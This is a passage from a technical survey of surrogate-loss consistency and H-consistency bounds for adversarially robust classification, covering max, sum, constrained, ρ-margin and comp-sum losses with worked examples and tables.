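The 2019 theorem covers polynomials of degree 2 and higher, and it concerns algorithms that must work for every distribution and output a classifier from the same set. It does not rule out a fast learner that outputs a more complicated classifier, or one that succeeds on the datasets people use. Some later summaries suggest a broader result. For example, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) write in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that optimising the adversarial loss is "NP-hard for most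 hypothesis sets".

Linear classifiers are an exception. If some linear classifier has adversarial risk 0, a polynomial-time algorithm can find one with risk as close to 0 as desired at the full perturbation budget, because the dual-norm formula gives the worst perturbation directly. Awasthi and colleagues leave the case where no classifier reaches zero risk to future work.

Training against perturbations with a surrogate loss requires finding the surrogate's largest value in each ball. If the surrogate is strictly decreasing in the margin, that value determines the lowest margin, so computing it exactly for a degree-2 classifier is still as hard as checking robustness.

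### Three families of surrogates

With more than two labels, a surrogate can combine the scores in several ways. In their 2022 paper, Awasthi and colleagues study three, each built from a non-negative, non-increasing function Φ such as the hinge or the exponential:

- The max loss is Φ(ρ_h(x, y)), a function of the margin alone.
- The sum loss adds up Φ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) over all wrong labels y′.
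- The constrained loss adds up Φ(−h(x, y′)) over all wrong labels y′, and requires the scores at each input to sum to 0.

The supremum-based version of each loss is its highest value over the ball of radius γ around x. In the sum and constrained losses, the adversary must use the same perturbed input for every wrong label in the sum.

The earlier linear example had weights (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−1, −1), the input (0.4, −0.2) and true label 1. For the constrained loss, we first subtract the average score from each score, which leaves every margin unchanged. The table gives the hinge versions under L_∞ with γ = 0.25.

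| Hinge surrogate | At x | Highest value in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Constrained | 1.67 | 2.00 |

All three reach their highest value at (0.15, −0.45), where label 3 wins. If Φ is convex, the supremum-based losses are also convex in the scores, because a supremum of convex functions is convex. Training a linear classifier is then a convex problem, which is a large part of the appeal of these losses. With two labels, the three families are the same up to a rescaling of the scores.

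### Convex surrogates that fail without an adversary

As the background section noted, some convex surrogates have no useful H-consistency bound even on clean data when there are three or more labels. To measure how badly they fail, write the bound as

clean estimation error ≤ G(surrogate estimation error),

where G is a non-decreasing function that must serve for every distribution. A useful G is close to 0 when the surrogate error is small. Awasthi and colleagues proved that for the max loss with a convex Φ, every such G is at least 1/2 everywhere. Even a classifier that minimises the surrogate risk exactly may therefore have a clean risk 1/2 above the minimum. The theorem needs only one input at which H can predict at least two labels and also contains a function that gives all labels the same score. Linear functions and one-hidden-layer networks meet this condition.

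One input and three labels with probabilities (1/2, 1/2, 0) are enough to produce the value 1/2. The margin of label 1 is at most its score minus the score of label 2, and the margin of label 2 is at most the negative of that difference, so the two margins sum to at most 0. Since Φ is convex and non-increasing, the average of Φ at these margins is at least Φ(0), and it equals Φ(0) when all three scores are equal. The tie rule then picks label 3, which is always wrong, while label 1 would be right half the time. The tie rule is not essential, because scores of 0, 0 and 0.001 give almost the same surrogate risk and make label 3 the strict winner.

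For the sum loss with the hinge function, the corresponding lower limit on G is 1/6. It arises at a single input with label probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The scores (1, 1, 0) have a loss of 1 if the true label is 1 or 2, and 4 if it is 3, so their conditional risk is 1/2 + 1/3 + 4/6 = 3/2, which is the minimum. The scores (1, 0, 0) also attain this minimum. They predict label 1, the best prediction, which is wrong with probability 1/2. For (1, 1, 0), the tie rule picks label 2, which is wrong with probability 2/3, a difference of 1/6.

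These failures depend on how a loss combines the scores, not on convexity alone. The sum loss has a useful clean bound with both the squared hinge and the exponential, and the constrained loss has one even with the hinge.

### All convex surrogates fail under attack

With an adversary, convex losses from the max, sum and constrained families all fail to give a useful bound. Awasthi and colleagues state the theorem for two labels. Suppose Φ is convex and non-increasing, H contains the zero function, and at some input x some function in H keeps the same prediction with a positive margin throughout the ball around x. Then any G that bounds the adversarial estimation error for the supremum-based max, sum or constrained loss is at least 1/2 everywhere.

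The proof needs a single input x with two equally likely labels. Write f for the two-label score function. The supremum-based surrogate risk is

½ sup Φ(f(x′)) + ½ sup Φ(−f(x′)),

where both suprema run over the ball around x. Since x lies in its own ball, this is at least ½Φ(f(x)) + ½Φ(−f(x)), and by convexity that is at least Φ(0). The zero function attains Φ(0), so it minimises the surrogate risk. With the hinge, for instance, its surrogate risk is 1, and no function has a lower one.

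The zero function has margin 0 for both labels, so its adversarial loss is 1 whichever label is true. A function that predicts the same label throughout the ball has the minimum adversarial risk, 1/2. The zero function therefore has a surrogate estimation error of 0 and an adversarial estimation error of 1/2. So G(0) is at least 1/2, and since G never decreases, G is at least 1/2 everywhere.

Including the minimizability gap does not improve the bound. With only one input, the minimal risk equals the lowest conditional risk, so the gap is 0 for both losses. The max-loss argument also extends to more than two labels if the additional labels have probability 0.

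### Does the failure come from the tie?

The zero function is suboptimal only because the adversarial loss counts a tie as an error for both labels. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, object to this convention. If a score of 0 meant "positive", the zero function would be right for one of the two labels and its adversarial risk would be 1/2, the minimum. They also point out that counting ties as errors would make every convex surrogate inconsistent on clean data. On a single input with two equally likely labels, the zero function would again minimise the surrogate risk, but its clean risk would be 1 instead of 1/2. This inconsistency would contradict the classical results for two labels.

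The objection is correct about the proof above, but a small change to the example removes the tie. Let f_n equal 1/n at x and −1/n at every other input. The ball around x contains both values, so each label has a worst margin of −1/n and the surrogate risk is Φ(−1/n). As n grows, this tends to Φ(0), the minimum. For the hinge loss, the surrogate risk is 1 + 1/n. The adversarial risk is 1 for every n under any tie rule, because the adversary can always find an input where the true label has a strictly negative margin.

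The example does not depend on the jump in f_n either. A linear function with a boundary through x and weights of dual norm 1/n has a worst margin of −γ/n for each label and leads to the same conclusion. The effect disappears at γ = 0, because f_n then predicts "positive" at the only input that matters and has the minimal risk of 1/2.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a version with infinitely many inputs, adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Both classes are uniform on the same ball, and the budget is large enough to move any input to any other. Under the paper's tie rule, the zero function minimises both the surrogate risk and the adversarial risk. The functions f_n, which are positive only at the centre, approach the minimum surrogate risk but not the minimum adversarial risk. Comparing the exact minimisers of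 the two risks is therefore not enough to establish consistency.

Awasthi and colleagues (2021) suggest that the lack of a principled surrogate may also explain why adversarial accuracy is so much lower than clean accuracy in practice. The proofs do not establish this, because they show only that some sequences of classifiers minimise the surrogate risk without minimising the adversarial risk, and training may produce other sequences.

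### Calibration and consistency

Many classical consistency proofs use calibration, a condition on one input at a time. A surrogate is calibrated if, at every input x and for all label probabilities, a conditional surrogate risk close enough to its lowest value guarantees that the conditional target risk is close to its lowest value. Calibration is the same as consistency for distributions concentrated on a single input.

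For clean two-label classification over H_all, calibration and consistency are equivalent. The minimal risk is the average of the minimal conditional risks, so a classifier with nearly minimal surrogate risk has nearly minimal conditional surrogate risk at most inputs. By calibration, its conditional error is also nearly minimal at those inputs.

This argument fails for the adversarial loss. In the example of the two touching intervals, the lowest conditional adversarial risk is 0 at almost every input, but every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least γ. So even the best classifier is far from the lowest conditional risk at some inputs, and calibration guarantees nothing there. Calibration is still necessary for consistency, because consistency must also hold for distributions on a single input.

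This difference led to a mistake. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers and showed that convex losses are not calibrated for the adversarial loss. They identified a class of non-convex losses that are calibrated, and concluded that these losses are consistent. Awasthi and colleagues proved this conclusion false, but the calibration results hold, except for small differences in definition.

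The counterexample uses inputs in the unit disk and two-label score functions f(x) = w · x whose weight vector has L_2 norm exactly 1. Each input x is labelled by the sign of w* · x, for a fixed vector w*, and this label is then flipped with some probability. The asymmetric flipping probabilities leave w* as the best linear classifier under the adversarial loss but move the minimiser of any continuous surrogate far from the direction of w*.

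The same construction covers supremum-based surrogates. Under L_2 with weights of norm 1, the strongest attack lowers the margin of the true label by exactly γ. The supremum-based version of a surrogate Φ is therefore an ordinary surrogate, Φ(t − γ), applied to the clean margin t, and this surrogate is also continuous.

Meunier and colleagues worked with H_all instead. They showed that a continuous, non-increasing loss φ that is strictly decreasing near 0 is adversarially calibrated exactly when it is calibrated on clean data and t = 0 does not minimise φ(t) + φ(−t). This excludes every convex loss. It also excludes the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^t), because φ(t) + φ(−t) equals 1 at every t, so 0 is a minimiser. Shifting the sigmoid to the right by a positive amount τ makes it calibrated. They conjectured that such shifted losses are also consistent but could not prove it.

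### A criterion for all measurable functions

Frank and Niles-Weed proved the conjecture a year later as part of a complete criterion for two labels and H_all. They assume that φ is continuous, non-negative and non-increasing, and that it tends to 0 for large margins. The supremum-based version of φ is then consistent with the adversarial loss for every distribution if and only if

½ inf [φ(t) + φ(−t)] < φ(0),

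where the infimum runs over all t. The left side is the lowest conditional surrogate risk at an input with two equally likely labels, and the right side is the risk of a zero score there.

| Loss φ(t) | Left side | φ(0) | Consistent for every distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Exponential | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 1/2 | 1/2 | no |
| Sigmoid shifted by τ = 1 | 1/2 | 0.73 | yes |
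| ρ-margin | 1/2 | 1 | yes |

Any convex loss fails, because the average of its values at t and −t, ½[φ(t) + φ(−t)], is never below its value at 0. For the hinge loss, this average is 1 for t between −1 and 1 and rises outside that range. For the ρ-margin loss, which is not convex, the average falls to 1/2 when the score is ρ or more, because the loss is 0 for one label and 1 for the other. Giving up convexity is not enough, however. Zhong reports that the supremum-based sigmoid loss, which is also nonconvex, has no useful H-consistency bound under mild conditions that most hypothesis sets in practice satisfy.

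The criterion works because it guarantees a constant a > 0 such that every score that minimises the conditional surrogate risk has an absolute value of at least a, whatever the label probabilities. For the ρ-margin loss, a can be ρ. Frank and Niles-Weed use the duality between the minimal adversarial risk and the best attack to show that the scores in a minimising sequence must then also stay away from 0. This rules out the sequence of functions with values 1/n and −1/n.

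Together with the result of Meunier and colleagues, the criterion implies that calibration is sufficient for consistency over H_all for the losses that Frank and Niles-Weed consider. Sufficiency is proved separately, and it does not hold over linear functions with weights of norm 1.

### Distributions on which convex surrogates still work

The criterion concerns losses that must work for every distribution, so a loss that fails it may still work for a particular one. Meunier and colleagues show that if a distribution has a minimal adversarial risk of 0, every loss calibrated on clean data, including the hinge, is adversarially consistent for that distribution. For example, if two intervals with different labels lie 0.3 apart, the hinge is adversarially consistent at budgets below 0.15.

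For other distributions with a density, the test is again whether the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, proves this for every loss that fails the criterion with equality, as every convex loss does. For two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, uniqueness holds at every budget. For two with the same variance and different means, it holds when the budget is less than half the distance between the means.

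The touching intervals show what goes wrong without uniqueness. With the negative label on [0, 1], the positive label on [1, 2] and a budget of 0.1, the table compares two score functions:

- Function A is −1 below 1 and +1 above.
- Function B is −1 below 0.9, then 0.01 up to 1, then −0.01 up to 1.1, and +1 above that.

| Score function | Clean risk | Adversarial risk | Supremum-based hinge risk | Supremum-based ρ-margin risk (ρ = 0.8) |
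|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.2 |

Function A attains the minimum in every column. Function B has twice the minimal adversarial risk and mislabels every clean input between 0.9 and 1.1, but its hinge risk is only 1 per cent above the minimum. Replacing 0.01 with smaller values brings function B's hinge risk as close to the minimum of 0.2 as desired without lowering its adversarial risk. Function A has a hinge loss of 2 on the examples within 0.1 of the boundary, which make up a tenth of the data, while function B has a hinge loss of just over 1 on twice as many examples. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for each of these errors, so its risk equals the adversarial risk for both functions.

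Frank (2025) calls the uniform example with identical classes fairly atypical. The interval example is less contrived, but its adversarial Bayes classifier is not unique at any positive budget. Frank leaves open which well-behaved distributions have a unique adversarial Bayes classifier in general. There is still no general method for finding all the optimal classifiers in more than one dimension, so nobody can currently check whether image data meet the condition for using a convex surrogate.

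### "No continuous surrogate is consistent"

The 2021 paper by Awasthi and colleagues summarises its negative result as the claim that no continuous surrogate loss is consistent in the adversarial setting without assumptions on the distribution. The ρ-margin loss is continuous, yet it satisfies the consistency criterion of Frank and Niles-Weed. Both theorems are correct because they concern different hypothesis sets.

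| Result | Hypothesis set | Surrogates | Distributions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2021 | w · x with weights of L_2 norm 1 | continuous functions of the margin, and supremum-based versions of the non-increasing ones | all | none is consistent |
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2022 | any set that contains 0 and can keep one label throughout some ball | supremum-based, convex, non-increasing | all | no bound below 1/2 |
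| Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023 | H_all | supremum-based, continuous, non-increasing, tending to 0 | all | consistent exactly when the criterion holds |
| Frank, 2024 | H_all | as in the row above, but failing the criterion | one distribution with a density | consistent exactly when the optimum is unique up to degeneracy |

The hypothesis set matters because it limits the scores a learner can give. In H_all, a learner can give every input a score of ρ or −ρ, and the ρ-margin loss then equals exactly 0 or 1. A linear function with weights of norm 1 cannot do this because its score at an input is the signed distance to the boundary. Inputs close to the boundary therefore always have small scores, and the norm constraint prevents scaling them up. The adversarial loss for this set jumps from 1 to 0 where the distance on the correct side passes γ. A continuous surrogate has no jump, so it weighs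 some distances differently, and the counterexample uses this difference.

Awasthi and colleagues also give conditions under which surrogates are consistent for restricted sets. For the supremum-based ρ-margin loss and one-hidden-layer networks with unbounded output weights, the conditions are that some network reaches the lowest ordinary ρ-margin risk of any measurable function and that the minimal adversarial risk over these networks is 0. The second condition can hold only if the classes are at least twice the budget apart.

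## Positive proofs: bounds that depend on the hypothesis set

The ρ-margin loss is not convex, but its supremum-based version is consistent with the adversarial loss over all measurable functions. A learner restricted to linear functions, or to networks of a fixed shape, needs a guarantee for its own hypothesis set H, which H-consistency bounds provide.

### Why a guarantee over all measurable functions is not enough

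Consistency over H_all only concerns classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum over all measurable functions. The surrogate risk of a linear classifier usually stays above that minimum, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Inequalities for H_all have a similar weakness. For cross-entropy on clean data, a classifier's clean risk exceeds the minimum clean risk by at most √(2t), where t is the amount by which its surrogate risk exceeds the minimum over H_all. If the best function in H has t = 0.08, no amount of training within H can bring the bound below 0.4.

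Training within H can even select the wrong classifier. Suppose the input is 1 with probability 0.8, always with a positive label, and 10 with probability 0.2, always with a negative label. Let H contain the functions f(x) = wx. Any positive w gives a clean risk of 0.2, and any negative w gives 0.8. The hinge risk is

0.8 · max{0, 1 − w} + 0.2 · max{0, 1 + 10w},

which is lowest at w = −0.1, where it equals 0.88. The hinge loss is consistent over H_all, yet its exact minimiser in H is wrong four times out of five. The input at 10 is rare, but its score changes ten times as fast with w, so it dominates the hinge risk.

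Conversely, an inconsistent loss can succeed within a restricted set. Long and Servedio (2013) proved this for the max hinge loss with three or more labels. If some function in H labels every example correctly and H contains every rescaled version of its functions, multiplying the correct function's scores by a large enough number brings the hinge risk arbitrarily close to 0. The clean risk never exceeds the hinge risk. Awasthi and colleagues turned this limit statement into an inequality that holds for every classifier in H. Zhong reports that Zhang and Agarwal (2020) found another remedy for linear models, which is to minimise the surrogate over a carefully chosen larger set of piecewise linear functions.

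### From one input to the whole distribution

All the bounds of Awasthi and colleagues come from one theorem, which reduces the problem to a comparison at a single input. The conditional regret of h at x is its conditional risk at x minus the lowest conditional risk that H allows there. Write Δ_T(h, x) for the regret under the target loss and Δ_S(h, x) for the regret under the surrogate. Suppose that a concave function Γ satisfies

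Δ_T(h, x) ≤ Γ(Δ_S(h, x))

for every h in H and every input x. Then every h in H satisfies

R_T(h) − R*_T ≤ Γ(R_S(h) − R*_S + M_S) − M_T.

Here R(h) is the risk of h, R* is the minimal risk within H, and M is the minimizability gap, each for the loss in the subscript.

The proof starts by averaging Δ_T(h, x) over inputs, which gives R_T(h) minus the average lowest conditional risk. By the definition of the gap, this equals R_T(h) − R*_T + M_T, and the same identity holds for the surrogate. The assumption at each input implies that the average of Δ_T is at most the average of Γ(Δ_S). Since Γ is concave, Jensen's inequality bounds the average of Γ(Δ_S) by Γ(R_S(h) − R*_S + M_S). Moving M_T to the right-hand side gives the theorem.

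For example, let Γ(t) = √(2t), and suppose two equally likely inputs have surrogate regrets of 0 and 0.08. Their target regrets are at most 0 and 0.4, so the average target regret is at most 0.2. The theorem applies Γ to the average surrogate regret, 0.04, and gives the weaker bound √0.08 ≈ 0.28.

The argument also covers the adversarial loss, even though its value at x depends on scores throughout the ball, because the proof never chooses the scores at each input separately. Any conflict between neighbouring inputs is reflected in the gaps. The theorem still requires a useful Γ, and none exists for the supremum-based hinge.

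For the clean hinge loss with two labels, the theorem holds with Γ(t) = t. In the example with inputs 1 and 10, H can reach any score at either input taken alone, so the lowest conditional risks are 0. The gaps therefore equal the minimal risks, 0.88 for the hinge loss and 0.2 for the zero-one loss. At w = −0.1 the surrogate estimation error is 0, and the theorem bounds the clean estimation error by 0.88 − 0.2 = 0.68. The true value is 0.6, so the bound is nearly exact, but it comes entirely from the gaps.

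### The three ρ-margin bounds

All three families of multi-class surrogates have adversarial bounds when the ρ-margin function replaces the convex one. Each bound requires H to be symmetric. This means that every label's score function comes from the same family, chosen independently of the other labels, and that at each input the functions in that family take at least two different values between them. Linear functions form a symmetric set when the limits on weights and offsets are the same for every label.

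For the max loss, let s(x) be the largest margin that functions in H can hold throughout the ball around x. Let m be the smallest value of s(x) over the inputs where H can hold a label. Awasthi and colleagues prove that

R_γ(h) − R*_γ ≤ (R_S(h) − R*_S + M_S)/k − M_γ, with k = min{1, m/ρ},

where R_γ is the adversarial risk and S is the supremum-based max loss.

To see where k comes from, suppose h predicts ŷ at x and the lowest margin of ŷ in the ball is t > 0. Every other label has a negative margin at x, so its surrogate loss is 1, while the loss for ŷ is 1 − min{1, t/ρ}. The conditional surrogate risk is then 1 − min{1, t/ρ} · η(ŷ|x), and the conditional adversarial risk is 1 − η(ŷ|x). By symmetry, for any label, including the most probable one, some hypothesis in H has lowest margin s(x) in the ball. Since t is at most s(x), the surrogate regret is at least min{1, s(x)/ρ} times the adversarial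 regret. If no label has a positive margin under h throughout the ball, both conditional risks are 1 and the same inequality follows.

With label probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), s(x) = 0.4 and ρ = 1, a function that keeps a margin of 0.4 for the second label has a conditional surrogate risk of 0.88. The lowest possible value is 0.80, so the surrogate regret is 0.08, which is 0.4 times the adversarial regret of 0.2.

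The bounds for the other two families have k = 1 but ask more of H:

- For the sum loss, H must contain, for each x, a function that keeps the labels in the same order throughout the ball, with every two scores at least ρ apart.
- For the constrained loss, H must contain, for each x, a function whose scores sum to 0 and whose score for every label except the most probable one is at most −ρ throughout the ball.

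When the scores lie at least ρ apart, the sum loss counts the wrong labels that score above the true one. If the label probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), ranking the labels by probability gives the lowest conditional risk, 0.3 · 1 + 0.2 · 2 = 0.7. Swapping the two most probable labels raises the risk by 0.2 to 0.9, and the adversarial regret is also 0.2. Swapping the two least probable labels raises the risk to 0.8, although the top-scoring label is still the most probable one. The sum loss therefore penalises mistakes in the order of the labels below the top one, which do not affect the adversarial loss.

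The set H_all meets these conditions, and so do linear functions and one-hidden-layer networks with unlimited offsets. Awasthi and colleagues point out that if offsets must lie between −B and B, the conditions still hold for a suitable ρ, because functions with zero weights have constant scores. For c labels, constant scores at least ρ apart fit into that range when ρ is at most 2B/(c − 1). The constrained loss requires a score of (c − 1)ρ for the top label, so ρ can be at most B/(c − 1). With ten labels and B = 1, these limits are about 0.22 and 0.11. The max-loss bound holds for every ρ, but its constant gets worse as ρ grows.

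### The constant for linear classifiers

Let the score of label y be w_y · x + b_y, with ‖w_y‖_q at most W and |b_y| at most B, and let the inputs have norm at most 1. The largest margin that such a function can hold at x uses the weights w and offset B for one label and −w and −B for all the others. By the dual-norm formula, its lowest value in the ball is

2(w · x − γ‖w‖_q + B).

If ‖x‖_p exceeds γ, the best choice of w has the largest allowed norm and points towards x, which gives s(x) = 2(W(‖x‖_p − γ) + B). If ‖x‖_p is at most γ, the ball contains the origin, where the weights have no effect, and the best choice is w = 0 with s(x) = 2B. The smallest value over all inputs is m = 2B, so

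k = min{1, 2B/ρ}.

With B = 0.2 and ρ = 1, k is 0.4. Ignoring the gaps, if the surrogate estimation error is 0.02, the adversarial estimation error is at most 0.02/0.4 = 0.05.

Zhong lists the same factor for the clean loss. The largest margin is 2B only at the origin in the clean case, but at every input within γ of the origin under attack. For one-hidden-layer networks, the factor is min{1, 2ΛB/ρ}, where Λ bounds the sum of the absolute output weights for each label.

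The theorem takes the smallest s(x) over all possible inputs so that it covers every distribution, but its proof needs only the inputs that occur. Suppose every input in the data has norm at least 0.5, with W = 1, B = 0.2 and γ = 0.1. Then s(x) is at least 2(0.4 + 0.2) = 1.2, so k is 1 at ρ = 1 and the factor of 2.5, which comes from inputs near the origin, disappears.

### What the max-loss bound adds

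Over H_all, the max-loss bound follows in one line. The supremum-based ρ-margin loss is never below the adversarial loss, because it equals 1 whenever the lowest margin is 0 or negative. The two minimal risks are also equal: giving the winning label a score of ρ and all others 0 makes the two losses identical without raising the adversarial risk. So

R_γ(h) − R*_γ ≤ R_S(h) − R*_S.

The bound has no gap term because the two gaps are equal and cancel. The constrained loss has the same two properties, so the same argument proves its bound.

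For the sum loss, by contrast, the bound can contain a leftover term even over H_all. Suppose three equally likely examples have different labels and their perturbation balls all share a point. The minimal adversarial risk is then 2/3. At the shared point, each pair of labels adds at least 1 to the total sum loss of the three examples, so the minimal surrogate risk is 1, which a constant ranking attains. The lowest conditional risks are 0 for both losses, so the gap is 1 for the sum loss and 2/3 for the adversarial loss, which leaves a term of 1/3 in the bound. The functions that minimise the surrogate risk here also minimise the adversarial risk, so this term is slack in the inequality.

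For a restricted H with k = 1, the max loss and the adversarial loss still have the same lowest conditional risk at every input. So M_S − M_γ = R*_S − R*_γ, and the theorem is equivalent to R_γ(h) ≤ R_S(h). How informative the bound is therefore depends on how far the minimal surrogate risk within H is above the minimal adversarial risk within H.

The two touching intervals give an exact case, again with γ = 0.1. Let H contain the functions f(x) = wx + b with |w| at most 5 and any b. For an example at distance d from the boundary, the steepest function with its threshold at 1 has a lowest margin of 5(d − 0.1). This function attains the minimum surrogate risk over H, which is 0.1 + ρ/10, while the minimal adversarial risk is 0.1.

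| ρ | Minimal surrogate risk | Leftover term M_S − M_γ | Share of examples on the sloping part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2% |

A smaller ρ makes the bound tighter, because the surrogate is closer to the adversarial loss. It also makes optimisation harder, because fewer examples have a margin between 0 and ρ, where the loss has a slope. Dividing ρ by ten has the same effect as multiplying every score by ten, so ρ does not affect the minimal risk when the hypothesis set has no limits on its weights and offsets.

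A tight bound does not help if training stops at a poor function. In the example with inputs 1 and 10, the clean ρ-margin risk with ρ = 1 reaches its minimum for w ≥ 1, where it equals the minimal clean risk of 0.2. The two gaps are both 0.2 and cancel, so the bound is as tight as possible. But the ρ-margin risk is constant at 0.8 for w below −0.1, and between −0.1 and 0 it decreases as w approaches −0.1. Gradient descent from any negative w therefore ends with a clean risk of 0.8. The hinge risk has no such flat region, but its only minimum is at the wrong classifier.

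### Smooth losses built from cross-entropy

Cross-entropy belongs to none of the three families. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, study a wider family that includes it, the comp-sum losses. Let u be the sum of e^(h(x, y′) − h(x, y)) over all wrong labels y′. The loss is Φ^τ(u), where

Φ^τ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−τ) − 1)/(1 − τ), and Φ^1(u) = ln(1 + u).

The parameter τ ≥ 0 controls how strongly the loss dampens large values of u. The table gives the loss when the classifier assigns the true label a probability of 1/4, so that u = 3. It also gives the estimation error on clean data that a surrogate estimation error of 0.02 allows, ignoring the gaps.

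| τ | Loss | Value at u = 3 | Allowed error, 10 labels | Allowed error, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sum-exponential | 3.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | cross-entropy | 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | generalised cross-entropy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 2 | mean absolute error | 0.75 | 0.20 | no limit |

For cross-entropy the bound is √(2t), and for mean absolute error it is t times the number of labels. Mao and colleagues prove that the form of the bound cannot be improved for τ between 0 and 1. For cross-entropy, a single input whose two possible labels have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 shows why. If both labels have the same score and the tie rule picks the less likely one, the surrogate regret is 0.0201, but the clean regret is 0.2.

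For the adversarial setting, Mao and colleagues replace the exponential function with the ρ-margin function and take the highest value over the ball:

ℓ_τ,ρ(h, x, y) = sup Φ^τ(Σ Φ_ρ(h(x′, y) − h(x′, y′))).

The sum runs over the wrong labels y′ and the supremum over the inputs x′ in the ball. If H meets the condition for the sum loss, the adversarial estimation error satisfies

R_γ(h) − R*_γ ≤ (R_τ,ρ(h) − R*_τ,ρ + M_τ,ρ)/Φ^τ(1) − M_γ.

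The constant 1/Φ^τ(1) is 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 at τ = 1 and 2 at τ = 2. The published theorem multiplies by Φ^τ(1) instead of dividing by it, which cannot be right. If there is one input with one certain label out of two, and the classifier confidently predicts the other, the adversarial estimation error is 1 and the surrogate estimation error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 at τ = 1, so the published bound would give 1 ≤ 0.48. Dividing gives equality in this example, and the proof works with that constant for any number of labels.

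This loss still has flat regions, so Mao and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that is easier to optimise. The slope of Φ^τ is at most 1 and that of the ρ-margin function at most 1/ρ in absolute value. Moving from x to x′ can therefore raise the loss by at most 1/ρ times the total change in the score differences. Let D(x) be the list of differences between the true label's score and each other score. For c labels and any ν of at least √(c − 1)/ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

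ℓ_τ,ρ(h, x, y) ≤ ℓ_τ(h/ρ, x, y) + ν · sup ‖D(x′) − D(x)‖₂.

The right-hand side is the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss. Its first term is the ordinary comp-sum loss on the unperturbed input, with all scores divided by ρ. With τ = 1 this is cross-entropy, which has a nonzero gradient even for badly misclassified examples. The second term, the smooth term, is the largest change in the score differences that a perturbation can cause. It is small when the scores barely move within the ball, whether or not the prediction is right. Training must still search the ball for the largest change.

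With ρ = 1, the guarantee requires ν to be at least 3 for 10 labels and at least about 10 for 100 labels. Mao and colleagues set both ρ and ν to 1 in their experiments on datasets with 10 and 100 labels, so the guarantee does not cover the loss they trained.

The bound for the smooth loss also differs in kind from the bound for ℓ_τ,ρ. It subtracts the minimal risk of ℓ_τ,ρ, not the minimal risk of the smooth loss itself:

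R_γ(h) − R*_γ ≤ (R_smooth(h) − R*_τ,ρ + M_τ,ρ)/Φ^τ(1) − M_γ.

The right-hand side can therefore stay above 0 even when the smooth loss is minimised perfectly. At a single input with two equally likely labels and τ = 1, the lowest smooth risk is ln 2, which the zero function attains. The minimal risk of ℓ_τ,ρ is (ln 2)/2, because a function can always predict one label and be wrong only on the other. The right-hand side is then 1/2, which equals the adversarial estimation error of the zero function. This agrees with the impossibility proof for convex surrogates, since for linear functions the smooth loss with τ = 1 is convex in the weights.

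### Rates for two labels over all measurable functions

Convex losses can still have useful bounds for particular distributions. Frank's 2025 paper on surrogate risk bounds gives such bounds for two labels and H_all. The bounds cover the ordinary supremum-based losses common in adversarial training and have no gap terms.

The bounds depend on the data after the best attack, which moves each class's inputs by at most γ so as to make the minimal surrogate risk as high as possible. Let η* be the conditional probability of the positive label in the attacked data. Suppose that η* is always at least α away from 1/2, a requirement called Massart's noise condition. For a surrogate φ, let C*(η) be the lowest conditional risk at an input whose positive label has probability η. If C*(1/2 − α) is below φ(0), then

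adversarial excess ≤ 2.62/(φ(0) − C*(1/2 − α)) × surrogate excess,

where an excess is a risk minus its minimum over H_all and 2.62 stands for (3 + √5)/2. The table gives the resulting multiplier.

| Loss | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ-margin | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Hinge | no bound | 26 | 5.2 |
| Exponential | no bound | 522 | 20 |

At α = 0 every distribution satisfies the condition, so the ρ-margin bound holds for all of them. The one-line argument above gives a multiplier of 1 for the ρ-margin loss. Frank also cites this sharper constant and says 2.62 may not be the best possible. For the convex losses, the multiplier grows without limit as α approaches 0.

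The proof compares an attacked input that has a positive score with a point in its ball that has a score of 0 or less. If the positive score is large, the surrogate loss differs clearly between the two points, which adds to the surrogate excess. If it is small, it is far from the scores that minimise the conditional surrogate risk, because η* is not close to 1/2, and this also adds to the excess. Choosing the cut-off between small and large scores to balance the two cases gives the constant 2.62.

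Massart's condition must hold for the attacked data, and it may fail there even if the original data satisfy it. In the example of the touching intervals, every original label is certain, so the original data satisfy the condition with α = 1/2. But the best attack makes the two classes coincide around the boundary, where η* becomes 1/2, so the condition fails. In another of Frank's examples, inputs are uniform on two intervals at distance δ on either side of 0, and the positive label has probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right. For budgets up to δ, the attacker gains nothing by moving any input, so the condition holds for the attacked data with α = 0.25. A hinge excess of 0.01 then allows an adversarial excess of up to about 0.05. Frank leaves open which assumptions on the original data guarantee the condition after the attack.

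If the minimal adversarial risk is 0, the multiplier is 1/φ(0), because the minimal surrogate risk is also 0 and the surrogate loss is at least φ(0) on every adversarial error. This multiplier is 1 for all three losses in the table.

A weaker bound covers distributions where η* comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 but equals it with probability 0, so that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Let N(z) be the smallest concave function that is never below the probability that η* lies within z of 1/2. For the hinge loss with surrogate excess t, the bound is

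adversarial excess ≤ 6(z + √(−2e · N(z) · ln 2N(z))), with z = t/6,

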